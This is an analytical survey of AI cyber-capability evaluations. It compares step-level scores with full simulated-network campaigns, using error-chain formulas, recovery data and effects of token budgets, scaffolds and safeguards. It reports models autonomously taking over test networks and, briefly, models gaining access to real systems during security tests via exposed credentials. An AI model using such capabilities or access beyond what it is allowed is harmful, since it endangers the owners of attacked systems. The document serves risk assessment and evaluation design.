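Supporters of campaign-level tests can answer AISI's objection about small numbers when the differences between models are very large. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones. AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A difference that large is clear with far fewer than 350 attempts, although it comes from only one network. Realism is a harder problem. The Last Ones has no defenders, so even after Mythos Preview finished the range, AISI could not be sure that the model could attack well-defended systems.

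Irregular has also tried to estimate how much difficulty coordination adds. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a scoring system that rates each step of a scenario, usually from 0 to 10, by how hard it would be for a person. It then combines the steps as follows:

*Scenario score = coordination score ÷ 5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))*

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the n steps. Because the formula uses exponentials, the hardest step largely determines the total. Coordination adds at most 2 points, a limit that Irregular calls its current best estimate.

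Irregular's worked example is a ten-step operation based on the methods of APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russian intelligence. The hardest step scores 3.4, which is within the range for a newcomer to security research. The whole operation scores 5.4, a level that requires an experienced researcher, so a tester who looked only at separate steps would underrate its difficulty. Coordination accounts for about 0.8 of the 2-point difference, and the rest comes from the accumulated difficulty of the other steps.

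The same formula partly supports the task-level view. If an operation contains one extremely hard step, most of its score comes from that step, and a test of that step alone would be quite informative. But the scores describe difficulty for people. Someone skilled enough to write an exploit can probably also remember which passwords they have found, whereas a model may be better at writing exploits than at remembering passwords.

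### Irregular's claim that task tests underestimate risk

In a post on CyScenarioBench labeled a working draft, Irregular says that models commonly do well on individual tasks but then fail to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors. It continues: "Task-only evaluations conceal these integration failures and therefore underestimate operational risk."

The observation is well supported, but the conclusion does not follow from it. If a test misses a model's failures, the model looks more capable than it is, and the test *overstates* the risk. Suppose an attack has five steps and a model succeeds at each one 90% of the time. If nothing goes wrong between the steps, it should complete the attack about 59% of the time. If it also loses track of the plan in half of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, the true rate is about 30%, half of what the task scores alone would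 suggest.

The early results from Irregular fit this pattern, since models with high task scores, such as GPT-5.3-Codex, completed none of its scenarios.

Task scores underestimate risk only if a model does better on the whole operation than its scores on the parts suggest. This could happen in several ways.

An operation may offer more than one route. A model with a 30% chance on each of three independent routes has a 66% chance of succeeding on at least one, but a test of any single route would give 30%. Real networks often have routes that their owners don't know about. AISI did not plant a route through Zero Energy, and the two models that solved it found their own. Liu and colleagues' agents also discovered previously unknown vulnerabilities outside the benchmark, including one in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program.

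The target may also be easier than the exploit puzzles. Kimi K3 never produced a full exploit against Chrome's V8 engine, but it completed The Last Ones once. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models built by four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) gained access to real systems while undergoing security tests. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. A model that scored low on difficult exploit puzzles could still have got in this way.

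The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that tests of a single agent cannot show what capabilities a large group might have. That criticism also applies to campaign-level tests, most of which use one agent. Zhuo and colleagues argue that attackers can profit from low success rates when attempts are cheap. A model that succeeds against 1% of targets would be expected to break into ten out of a thousand, so a near-zero completion rate on a campaign-level test is less reassuring than it looks.

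Irregular's claim is most convincing when applied to change over time. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, success on whole scenarios more than doubled, while task scores rose much less. Someone who relied on the task scores would have underestimated how much the danger grew, even if they had overestimated the danger at first.

A developer who relies on task scores will restrict some models unnecessarily if the scores overstate risk, and may release a dangerous model with weak safeguards if they understate it. The evidence supports a more modest version of Irregular's claim, that task-only tests misjudge operational risk but can err in either direction, depending on the model and the target.

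### The case for uplift trials and field evidence

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that a model's completion of a dangerous task is not direct evidence of risk. A standard risk assessment covers what could go wrong, how often it will happen and how bad it would be. A capability test identifies something that could go wrong but only partly indicates how often it will happen. That also depends on whether attackers have a reason to use the model, such as saving money, reaching more victims, needing less skill or avoiding detection. How much harm they do depends on who they are and whether the model lets them do anything they couldn't do before.

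Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing reports for 2023, even though language models can write convincing fraudulent emails and OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group saw attacks rise gradually until March 2023 and then drop suddenly, and it attributed the drop to the closure of Freenom's free domain-name programme. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited the attackers. They also cite an argument by the researcher Cormac Herley that scammers make their emails unconvincing on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If Herley is right, tests of persuasive writing measure the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that slow adoption could also explain the figures.

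This approach is much like Google DeepMind's method, since both are ways to find the stage that holds attackers back. But Rodriguez and colleagues identified that stage by asking experts how many resources each stage would take, while Lukošiūtė and Swanda looked at what happened once one stage took few resources.

In biology, success also depends on materials and practical laboratory skill, and a test run entirely on a computer measures neither. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) says the most risk-relevant evidence there comes from trials of how much a model helps experts, although these trials have no standard format. For cybersecurity, the paper chooses The Last Ones as its main indicator, arguing that it covers the whole attack and directly measures the probability of success. The second claim is too strong, because the test network has no defenders. Still, the paper's choices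 show that it can be reasonable to trust campaign-level tests in cybersecurity and human trials in biology.

Access and price also matter. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives the example of a model that is no more capable than its predecessor but cuts the cost of a cyberattack from $100,000 to $1,000. Success rates would not change, but many more people could afford the attack.

Something similar may have happened in late 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency attributed the rise largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. None of the weaknesses were new, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, so a test designed to detect new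 capabilities could easily have missed the cause.

The same events show that field evidence arrives late, which is the main weakness of waiting for it. On 22 September, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but that no one had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC dated the rise to September. Anyone reassured by the lack of an observed rise would have been wrong almost immediately.

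Field evidence is also a poor way to compare models. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* notes that discoveries in real software depend on the choice of system, the timing, the tools, the operator and luck. Once a flaw is public, it is no longer a fair test of discovery. Uplift trials avoid some of these problems because researchers control the conditions, but they measure only the model and tools that existed at the time. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) argues that attackers can keep improving their agents, and that most audits of leading models do not account for this.

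### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about whether scores on separate steps can be combined into a forecast for a whole campaign. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) attempts this for cybercrime by prompting a language model to act as a cybersecurity expert, analyse what a benchmark task implies about capability, and then work through an attack one step at a time. The prompts include a warning that uncertainty increases with distance from the benchmark. Forecasts like this could make most campaign-level tests unnecessary if models rarely fail between steps. But if such failures are common and vary from model to model, no formula based on task scores alone will be reliable.

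It is also unclear how much of the conflict comes from test conditions. Long operations need more tokens, better memory and better tools than short puzzles do, so a restrictive set-up can understate a model's ability at campaigns more than its ability at puzzles. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* recommends testing the model, its tools and the software that coordinates them as one system. If the gap closes when testers improve the set-up, it is not evidence that the model cannot plan.

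The person using a model can make the risk higher or lower than a test suggests. A skilled operator can provide the coordination that the model lacks, in which case the task scores may be the better guide and a failed campaign understates the risk. But a novice in a laboratory may be unable to carry out even correct instructions, and then both kinds of test overstate the risk.

The most direct way to decide which results to trust would be to check which have predicted real events. That requires scores recorded before a model's release and a consistent record of what attackers did afterwards. Without such a record, each side can cite the incidents that support its view. *AI Security Priorities* proposes a dataset of past operations that would record, in the same form for every case, the capabilities used, the attackers' goals, the state of the defences and the outcome.

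## Whether scores on single steps predict success of the whole

The simplest way to turn scores on single steps into a forecast for a whole campaign is to multiply them. Suppose a campaign has *n* steps, the model has the same chance *p* of succeeding at each, the steps are independent, and one failure ends the attempt. Then:

*Chance of finishing = pⁿ*

Small differences in *p* make a large difference to the chance of finishing a long chain. On a test of separate steps, a model that succeeds 95% of the time and one that succeeds 99% of the time would be only four points apart. Over 32 steps, the length of AISI's range The Last Ones, the first would finish 19% of the time and the second 72%.

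The formula also gives the longest chain that a model can finish with a chosen success rate *s*, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out:

*n = ln s ÷ ln p*

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of about 13 steps. At 99% the limit is about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is about 693. Sinha and colleagues tested how many steps models could complete by giving them long sums. Each model got a list of words with a number attached to each, and had to look up a series of words and add their numbers. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one go with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If the error rate was constant, those lengths imply success rates of about 99.99% and 99.95% per step. A test of single steps would almost certainly miss that gap, even though it led to a fivefold difference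 in length.

The formula leaves out recovery. If the model puts right a share *r* of its failed steps, it loses a step only when it fails and does not recover:

*Chance of finishing = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ*

If a model can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success as on the first attempt, then *r* equals *p*. The 95% model would then fail 0.25% of its steps and finish 92% of the time, more often than the 99% model does without retries. Fixing half of the errors has the same effect as making half as many, so recovery matters as much as skill here. A task-level test that records only a pass rate measures *p* but not *r*.

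### A worked reversal

An average over steps can also rank two models in the wrong order. Model A below is better than model B at almost everything but has one serious weakness:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on 31 of the steps | 99% | 95% |
| Success rate on the remaining step | 10% | 95% |
| Average success rate per step | 96.2% | 95.0% |
| Chance of finishing all 32 steps | 7% | 19% |

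Putting A's average into the simple formula gives a forecast of 29%, about four times the true figure. The formula always overestimates campaign success when steps are uneven, because for a given average, a chain is most likely to be finished when every step is equally easy.

The step score does not reliably fix the problem, because it depends on where the hard step comes. If the hard step is the twelfth, A completes about 12 steps on average and B about 15. If it is the last, A completes about 27 and appears far stronger than B, although A's chance of finishing is still 7%.

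### Errors that persist

Assuming that retries are independent is close to the best case, because a model may fail a second time for the same reason as the first. Suppose two models both score 95% on separate steps. The first has a 5% chance of failing any step, while the second always succeeds at 19 out of 20 kinds of step and always fails at the twentieth. Without retries, each would complete about 19% of a large set of 32-step networks. Allowing one retry per step raises the first model's success rate to 92% but leaves the second's unchanged.

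Real agents seem to fall somewhere in between. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, runs each of its tasks several times. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of these runs by Nguyen and Fithian, which found that the runs of a task all succeed or all fail in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they were independent.

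*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured recovery directly in 1,259 recorded runs of agents working in desktop programs and on websites. Language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The agents recovered without help from 54.8% of their errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks, usually within two or three steps. A model that succeeds at 95% of steps would finish a 32-step chain 48% of the time with the desktop recovery rate and 33% with the web rate. Both figures are well above 19% but far below 92%.

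Recovery also varied between models. On tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%. If both succeeded at 95% of steps and recovered from failed steps at these rates, they would finish 56% and 40% of 32-step chains. Desktop errors are not the same as failed steps in a cyberattack, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how two models with equal task scores could differ by 16 percentage points in how often they complete a campaign.

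The completion rates partly support the chain model. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. Recovering from some errors was no better than recovering from none, as one would expect if a single unrepaired error is enough to make a task fail. However, agents still completed a fifth of the tasks in which they recovered from no errors, so many errors did not prevent completion.

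### Errors that compound

An error can also make later errors more likely. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, with human-verified labels marking where each run first went wrong. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

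Those numbers do not prove that errors cause more errors. Some tasks are harder than others, and wrong steps would cluster in the hard ones even if no mistake affected the next step. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns, then rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when more of the answers in their history were wrong. With a fully correct history, the largest models were still almost perfect at that turn.

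The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Since leading models now reason this way, seeing their own mistakes may not hurt their performance much. But an agent in a real environment can also make mistakes that better reasoning will not necessarily undo, such as deleting a file or locking an account.

Compounding matters only when a model could otherwise recover from a failure, and recovery seems to depend heavily on feedback. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents still solved the task in 72% of runs after a first mistake, while computer-use agents did so in only 19%. They attribute the difference to the failing tests and error messages that software agents can use to detect mistakes. Cyberattacks give mixed feedback. An agent can easily see that a password was rejected, but if it searches a machine and overlooks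 a password, the result looks the same as if there were none.

Long runs can cause errors even without earlier mistakes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) scored three abilities separately over long runs: recognising records seen earlier, processing the current record, and keeping a count. Recognition errors rose as the runs got longer, while processing stayed stable and the count stayed perfect. When the test added irrelevant text before each step, the count failed in every repetition. A short test of processing would have missed both the recognition errors and the counting failures.

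In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) extended tasks by adding subtasks, and collected over 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As tasks grew longer, success rates stayed steady or declined gradually at first, then dropped sharply. The simple formula predicts the largest absolute drop at the start, so this pattern suggests that the error rate rose with length. Some of the added subtasks may also have been harder than the original ones. Even a modest rise matters over many steps. If a model's error rate climbs steadily from 5% at the first step to 10% at the last, its chance of finishing 32 steps is 8%, compared with 19% if the rate stays at 5%.

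### Easy targets and alternative routes

For the same average score per step, a model is less likely to finish a campaign if some steps are harder than others. If the difficulty varies between campaigns instead, the model finishes more of them on average. Suppose a model succeeds at 99% of steps on half of all networks and 91% on the other half. Its average is 95%, which gives a forecast of 19% of campaigns finished. It would finish 39%, because it completes 72% of campaigns on the easier networks and 5% on the harder ones. An attacker who can choose targets would finish a larger share by picking the easier networks.

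Alternative routes also push results above the forecast. Suppose there is a second way around model A's hard step, and each model has a 50% chance of making it work. A's chance of finishing rises from 7% to 40%, while B's barely changes, from 19% to 20%. The extra route therefore puts A ahead of B, as their average scores suggested. This gain depends on the two routes failing for different reasons. If both require the skill that A lacks, the second adds almost nothing.

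A model that is good at finding ways around obstacles could do better on Irregular's scenarios, which allow several paths, than on the fixed chain of The Last Ones, even if the individual steps were equally hard.

| Change to the simple formula | Forecast from step scores | Chance of finishing | Campaign result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One independent retry per step | 19% | 92% | Above forecast |
| Recovery from 33% or 55% of errors | 19% | 33% or 48% | Above |
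| Error rate rises from 5% to 10% during the run | 19% | 8% | Below |
| One step at 10%, the rest at 99% | 29% | 7% | Below |
| The same, with a second route around the hard step | 29% | 40% | Above |
| Half of networks at 99% per step, half at 91% | 19% | 39% | Above |

One model can combine several of these effects. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) treats a run as a Markov chain, a series of moves between states that eventually ends in success or failure. A simple version could have one state for "on track" and another for "in trouble", with a probability for each move between them. The method estimates the probabilities from recorded runs and checks whether the model fits. It needs recordings of long runs because scores on isolated tasks don't measure how often an agent gets out of trouble.

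### Whether the failure rate changes during a task

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. The answer affects any forecast that uses results on short tasks to predict results on long ones.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents face a constant hazard, meaning the same risk of failing in every minute of a task. This fitted METR's results on 170 tasks, whose length METR measures by how long people take to complete them. Ord's model is the chain formula with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very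 good at recovering from mistakes.

Ord revised this view in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis that let the hazard change over time:

*Chance of success = exp(−(t ÷ c)ᵏ)*

Here *t* is the length of the task and *c* sets the overall scale. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls during the task if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. If an agent completes tasks of a given length half the time, its chance of success on a task four times as long is 6% with a constant hazard and about 20% with a *k* of 0.6. A forecast based on a constant hazard would therefore be too pessimistic about long tasks.

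Zhao replied that METR's curve cannot show whether the hazard falls within a task. The hazard could be constant within each task but higher in some tasks than in others. As tasks get longer, successes on the high-hazard tasks would then disappear first, and the remaining successes would come mostly from tasks where the hazard was always low. The overall curve would flatten as if agents became less likely to fail the longer they worked on a task. Ord had raised the same possibility in a footnote in 2025.

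Zhao addressed this by using METR's repeated runs. If the hazard is constant within each task, the chance of succeeding twice at a one-hour task equals the chance of succeeding once at a two-hour task. That holds even if tasks differ in difficulty, provided the mix of difficulties is the same at both lengths. If the hazard falls during a task, the single two-hour run should succeed more often, because the hazard is lower in its second hour than in its first.

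No model's results clearly showed a falling hazard. For the five leading models in the older of METR's two datasets, the results pointed to a rising one. The newer dataset showed weaker evidence of a rise, which disappeared when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. A rise could also mean that longer tasks are harder for an agent per minute of human time, even if the hazard stays constant during each task. Telling these explanations apart would require testing agents on the same task cut to several lengths.

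The evidence therefore does not support a general correction to the simple formula. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It predicts that long runs will either end well or derail seriously, with a trigger that researchers cannot yet reliably forecast. If so, two models with similar average scores could have very different chances of derailing.

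### Finding out why a model stalls

GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of The Last Ones, a step that Opus 4.6 got past. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan.

The spread of stopping points would give a first clue to why runs fail. With a constant 5% error rate, failures would be scattered along the chain, so most of ten runs would be unlikely to stop at the same step. If they did, that would suggest something about the step was stopping them, but it could still be a memory problem. If the step requires a password that the model found much earlier, forgetting it would stop every run there. AISI's averages do not show how many runs stopped at each step.

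Reading the transcripts may not settle the question either. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in long runs. The best result was 32.3% in computer use and 26.8% in software engineering. In 84.1% of failed runs in those two areas, the final step looked correct, so a run may go wrong long before it ends.

*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026) varied how much planning a model had to do as an agent in two simulated company networks. The agent either received an expert's list of subtasks, wrote its own list, or worked with full autonomy. Five other models then judged what had limited each run. In the simpler network, they mostly cited poor execution when the agent had the expert's list, and mostly planning or recovery when it had full autonomy. In the other network, they often cited planning or recovery even when the agent had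 the expert's list. No agent reached the last three of the ten subtasks in that network.

An agent that is given a plan therefore still has to plan how to carry out each subtask. The study is only suggestive, because it examined the best run in each condition and relied on models' judgements. *Incalmo* (2025) isolates planning more cleanly by having a language model choose high-level actions and a separate layer of software carry them out. If GLM-5.2 got past its stall with such a layer, the likely cause of the stall would be a lack of technical skill.

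Restarting the model near the stalled step would be a more direct test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that the 32 steps of The Last Ones fall into nine milestones, which could serve as restart points. Testers could save the network just before the stall and give GLM-5.2 progressively less help:

| What the model receives | Likely problem if it first fails here |
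|---|---|
| The required technique as a separate puzzle | It lacks the basic skill |
| The saved network, accurate notes and the next goal | It cannot apply the skill in a real network |
| The same network and notes, but no next goal | It cannot work out what to do next |
| The same network and the full record of a mistake-free run | It cannot use a long history |
| The network and record from its own stalled run | Its earlier mistakes are holding it back |

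If the model failed only in the last condition, testers could run it again with its own record on the mistake-free network. Success would suggest that damage to the network had caused the stall, and failure would suggest that the record had. This adapts Sinha and colleagues' method of replacing a model's flawed history with a correct one.

Opus 4.6 should be tested under the same conditions, because a restart might make the step easier for every model. About 20 runs per condition would usually be enough to distinguish a 10% success rate from a 60% one. AISI estimated that a full run with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so 100 runs would cost at most $4,600, and restarted runs should need fewer tokens. Conclusions about GLM-5.2's planning in general would still require tests on other ranges.

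Testers should also start GLM-5.2 just after the step where it stalled, since it has never attempted most of the later steps on the range. If it completed them all, its low step score would reflect a single obstacle. A person with the missing skill could then help the model past that step and leave the rest of the attack to it.

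## How test conditions can create a disagreement

AISI gave each model at most 2.5 million tokens per narrow task but up to 100 million per run on The Last Ones. Some of the disagreement between the two tests could therefore come from the difference in token budget rather than the kind of test. Other comparisons have similar problems, because testers rarely run puzzles and ranges under the same conditions.

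A difference in test conditions can reverse two models' ranking or change the gap between their scores if it affects one model more than the other. If it shifts both scores equally, the ranking stays the same, but a model may still cross a capability threshold.

### Token budgets

AISI uses the 2.5 million cap for its trend line, which tracks the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. At that success rate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. Using the same cap for every model lets AISI compare new models with old ones. Without the cap, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a length for them.

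The cap makes task scores too low, especially for recent models, which gain the most from extra tokens, so the trend line probably understates progress. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded that trend even with the cap.

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI tested how token budgets affected the performance of seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on its two ranges. Each tenfold increase in tokens improved performance by about the same amount, with no sign of a plateau. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens, which requires no technical skill from the operator, improved results by up to 59%. Newer models also did better on the same budget. At 10 million tokens, the average on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to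 9.8 for Opus 4.6.

These figures help explain the disagreement over GLM-5.2, which matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but stalled at step 11 of the range. With 10 million tokens, Opus 4.6 did not reach step 11 on average, and GLM-5.2 kept pace with it up to that point. If AISI had capped its range runs at 10 million tokens, the two models would probably have looked about equal on both tests.

The gap at 100 million tokens is still real, and it matters because a full run costs an attacker less than $100. But the gap may not be specific to long operations. Opus 4.6 might also outperform the other model on the narrow tasks if both had more tokens, which AISI could check by raising the cap.

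The two budgets are closer than they look, since 100 million tokens over 32 steps is about 3 million per step. However, a model on a range can save tokens on the easy steps and use them on a hard one. A model can't carry unused tokens from one puzzle to the next, so a model that gets stuck has more tokens available on the range.

A budget can also put two models in a different order. Suppose model C averages 10 steps at 10 million tokens and gains 3 steps for each tenfold increase, while model D averages 8 steps and gains 6:

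| Token budget | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 8.2 steps | 4.4 steps |
| 10 million | 10 | 8 |
| 46 million | 12 | 12 |
| 100 million | 13 | 14 |

Model C does better with a small token budget and model D with a large one. If testers gave both models a small budget for puzzles and a large one for ranges, C could lead on the puzzles and D on the ranges. D would then seem better at long operations, when it was only better at using extra tokens.

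### Ceilings and floors

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview differed on only one of AISI's six longest narrow tasks, where GPT-5.5 fell short because of the budget cap. It solved that task on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

The suite has no task longer than 12 hours, so it cannot measure how quickly either model's reliability would fall on longer work. Only the ranges could still reveal a difference between the two models on such work.

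A saturated test can hide a model's lead in individual skills. A much better result on a range can then seem to come from planning or persistence alone. Irregular points out that saturated tests are still useful for comparing smaller models and for checking that a new version has not lost an ability. They are poor measures of the upper limit of the best models' abilities.

Tests that are too hard have the opposite problem. On AISI's 7-step industrial range, the most recent of the seven models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and no run got past step 3. Models could have differed a lot in their ability to attack industrial equipment and still received the same scores.

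A ceiling on task scores and a floor on campaign scores can make steady improvement look like two different rates of progress. Suppose a model's success rate on single steps rises from 80% to 95%, then to 99%. Under the simple chain formula, its chance of finishing 32 steps rises from 0.1% to 19%, then to 72%. The task score improves more in the first increase and the completion rate in the second, although only skill at single steps has changed. This could partly explain Irregular's results, which showed a big jump on tasks in 2025 and on scenarios in 2026.

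The unit used to measure progress also matters. The best run in AISI's budget study completed 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, or 69%. AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole range, or 43%. On average, each of the remaining ten steps would take about three times as long as each of the first 22. Counting steps therefore makes a model that stops there look closer to finishing than counting human time would.

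### Scaffolds

AISI runs its narrow tasks with a simple scaffold, which lowers the scores. Long operations depend more on memory and tools, so using the same scaffold for both tests would probably exaggerate the difference between their results. A fair comparison of abilities may require a scaffold that suits each test.

The main danger for rankings is giving one model a better scaffold than another. A developer's own scaffold may suit its models better than a general-purpose one does, so a comparison that mixes the two will tend to favour that developer. Testers can check for this by running every model in a common scaffold, then in the best scaffold available for that model.

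The starting information also has to match. In FrontierCyber, Irregular fixes the access, tools, credentials, information and budget for each challenge. Irregular warns that small changes to the target, such as adding a browser extension or changing a setting, can create or remove a route to the goal.

### Known solutions in training data

A puzzle's published solution may be in a model's training data. Custom-built networks are less likely to appear there, so prior exposure usually raises task scores more than campaign scores. A model could do well on familiar puzzles and badly on an unfamiliar network without having any particular weakness in planning.

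The bias also depends on when each test is run. Irregular says that a June run of one model and a September run of another are not comparable, even on the same version of FrontierCyber. Someone may have published a flaw between the runs, which would make the challenge easier for the model tested later. Testing both models on puzzles written after their training ended would remove most of this advantage.

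### Safeguards

Safeguards lower a model's score when they make it refuse tasks, and refusal rates can differ greatly between models. OpenAI tested its cyber safeguards with its own set of attempts to get around them, and found that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If a tester used similar requests with safeguards on, GPT-5.6 Sol could easily score higher than Astra even though it is the weaker model.

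Refusals also tend to affect campaigns more than tasks. If a model refused 2% of the time at random, its score on separate tasks would drop by at most 2 percentage points. But it would refuse at least once in 48% of 32-step campaigns, and each refusal could end the run. Excluding the refused runs, as Liu and colleagues did with Opus 4.7, avoids this bias but can introduce another if the model refuses more often on certain kinds of target.

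Tests with safeguards off are better for estimating what a model could do if someone stole it or bypassed its restrictions, while tests with safeguards on are better for estimating what an ordinary user could do with it. Because the two settings answer different questions, their results can differ without contradicting each other.

### Small samples

Small samples make false disagreements common, though they don't push scores in a particular direction. Suppose one of two models is slightly better at tasks, but both have a 50% chance of finishing a range. If each gets ten runs, the model that is better at tasks will finish fewer than the other about 41% of the time. Their totals will differ by at least three about 26% of the time.

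The risk grows when testers compare many pairs of models and report the most surprising result. To confirm a reversal, they should test that pair again with new runs, because they picked it based on the original ones.

### Zero Energy

Test conditions matter even when a result is too clear to be chance. AISI published such a result on 1 December 2026 for its hardest range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps and that the NCSC helped review its security architecture.

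*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network that AISI used to test whether models could find and exploit a route it had not planted. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, with automated protection on its machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Each model started with a connection to the network but no credentials. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows systems and gave it no other guidance.

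| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | None | 11 of 11 completed runs | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin reported that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and that its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

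AISI also found it striking that the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges, where a planted route may have made such work unnecessary.

The difference between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be due to chance. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had failed only three attempts, comparing those failures with GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes using Fisher's test would give a p-value of about 0.002. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The pass-or-fail score shows that it failed under these conditions, but not how close it came to succeeding.

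The Astra models' perfect scores also depended on generous limits. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so if AISI had stopped every run at 70 million, the model would have solved the range at most 6 times in 12. With a 24-hour limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would still have succeeded in at least 6 of its 12 runs, but GPT-6 Astra in at most 5 of 11. Without such limits, both models solve Zero Energy in every run, so only time and cost can distinguish them.

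AISI listed many differences between the test and a real attack. They bias the result in different directions:

| Condition | Likely effect, compared with an attack on a similar real company |
|---|---|
| No security team watching or responding | Too high |
| A router fault gave the models unintended access to internal systems | Too high |
| One Windows protection was off, and the patches dated from before September 2026 | Too high |
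| The goal was only to gain administrative control | Too high for attacks that also require staying hidden or causing damage |
| Safeguards were off | Too high for public use, but appropriate for measuring capability |
| The models had no internet access | Too low |
| No human guided the models, and AISI could have used a better scaffold or a larger budget | Too low |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Could be either, since there were fewer ways in but less to search |

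The lack of a security team is probably the most important caveat. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given defenders a long time to notice it. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the model could avoid detection or keep its access on a live network.

The router fault is also serious because it let the models skip part of the attack. They had no credentials, but AISI says they effectively started from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold. This makes Zero Energy a poor test of breaking in from outside. It affects comparisons with the earlier ranges less, because those ranges also assumed that the attacker had gained initial access. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

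These caveats weaken conclusions about real companies more than they weaken the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested under the same conditions that made the range easier, and it still failed. But those conditions could have affected the size of the gap if the Astra models were better at noticing and using the unintended access.

AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for what the models can do in this environment, since better tools or a larger budget could only reveal more ability. But success against real companies could fall below that floor, because active defenders might stop attacks that worked on the range. AISI also did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker.

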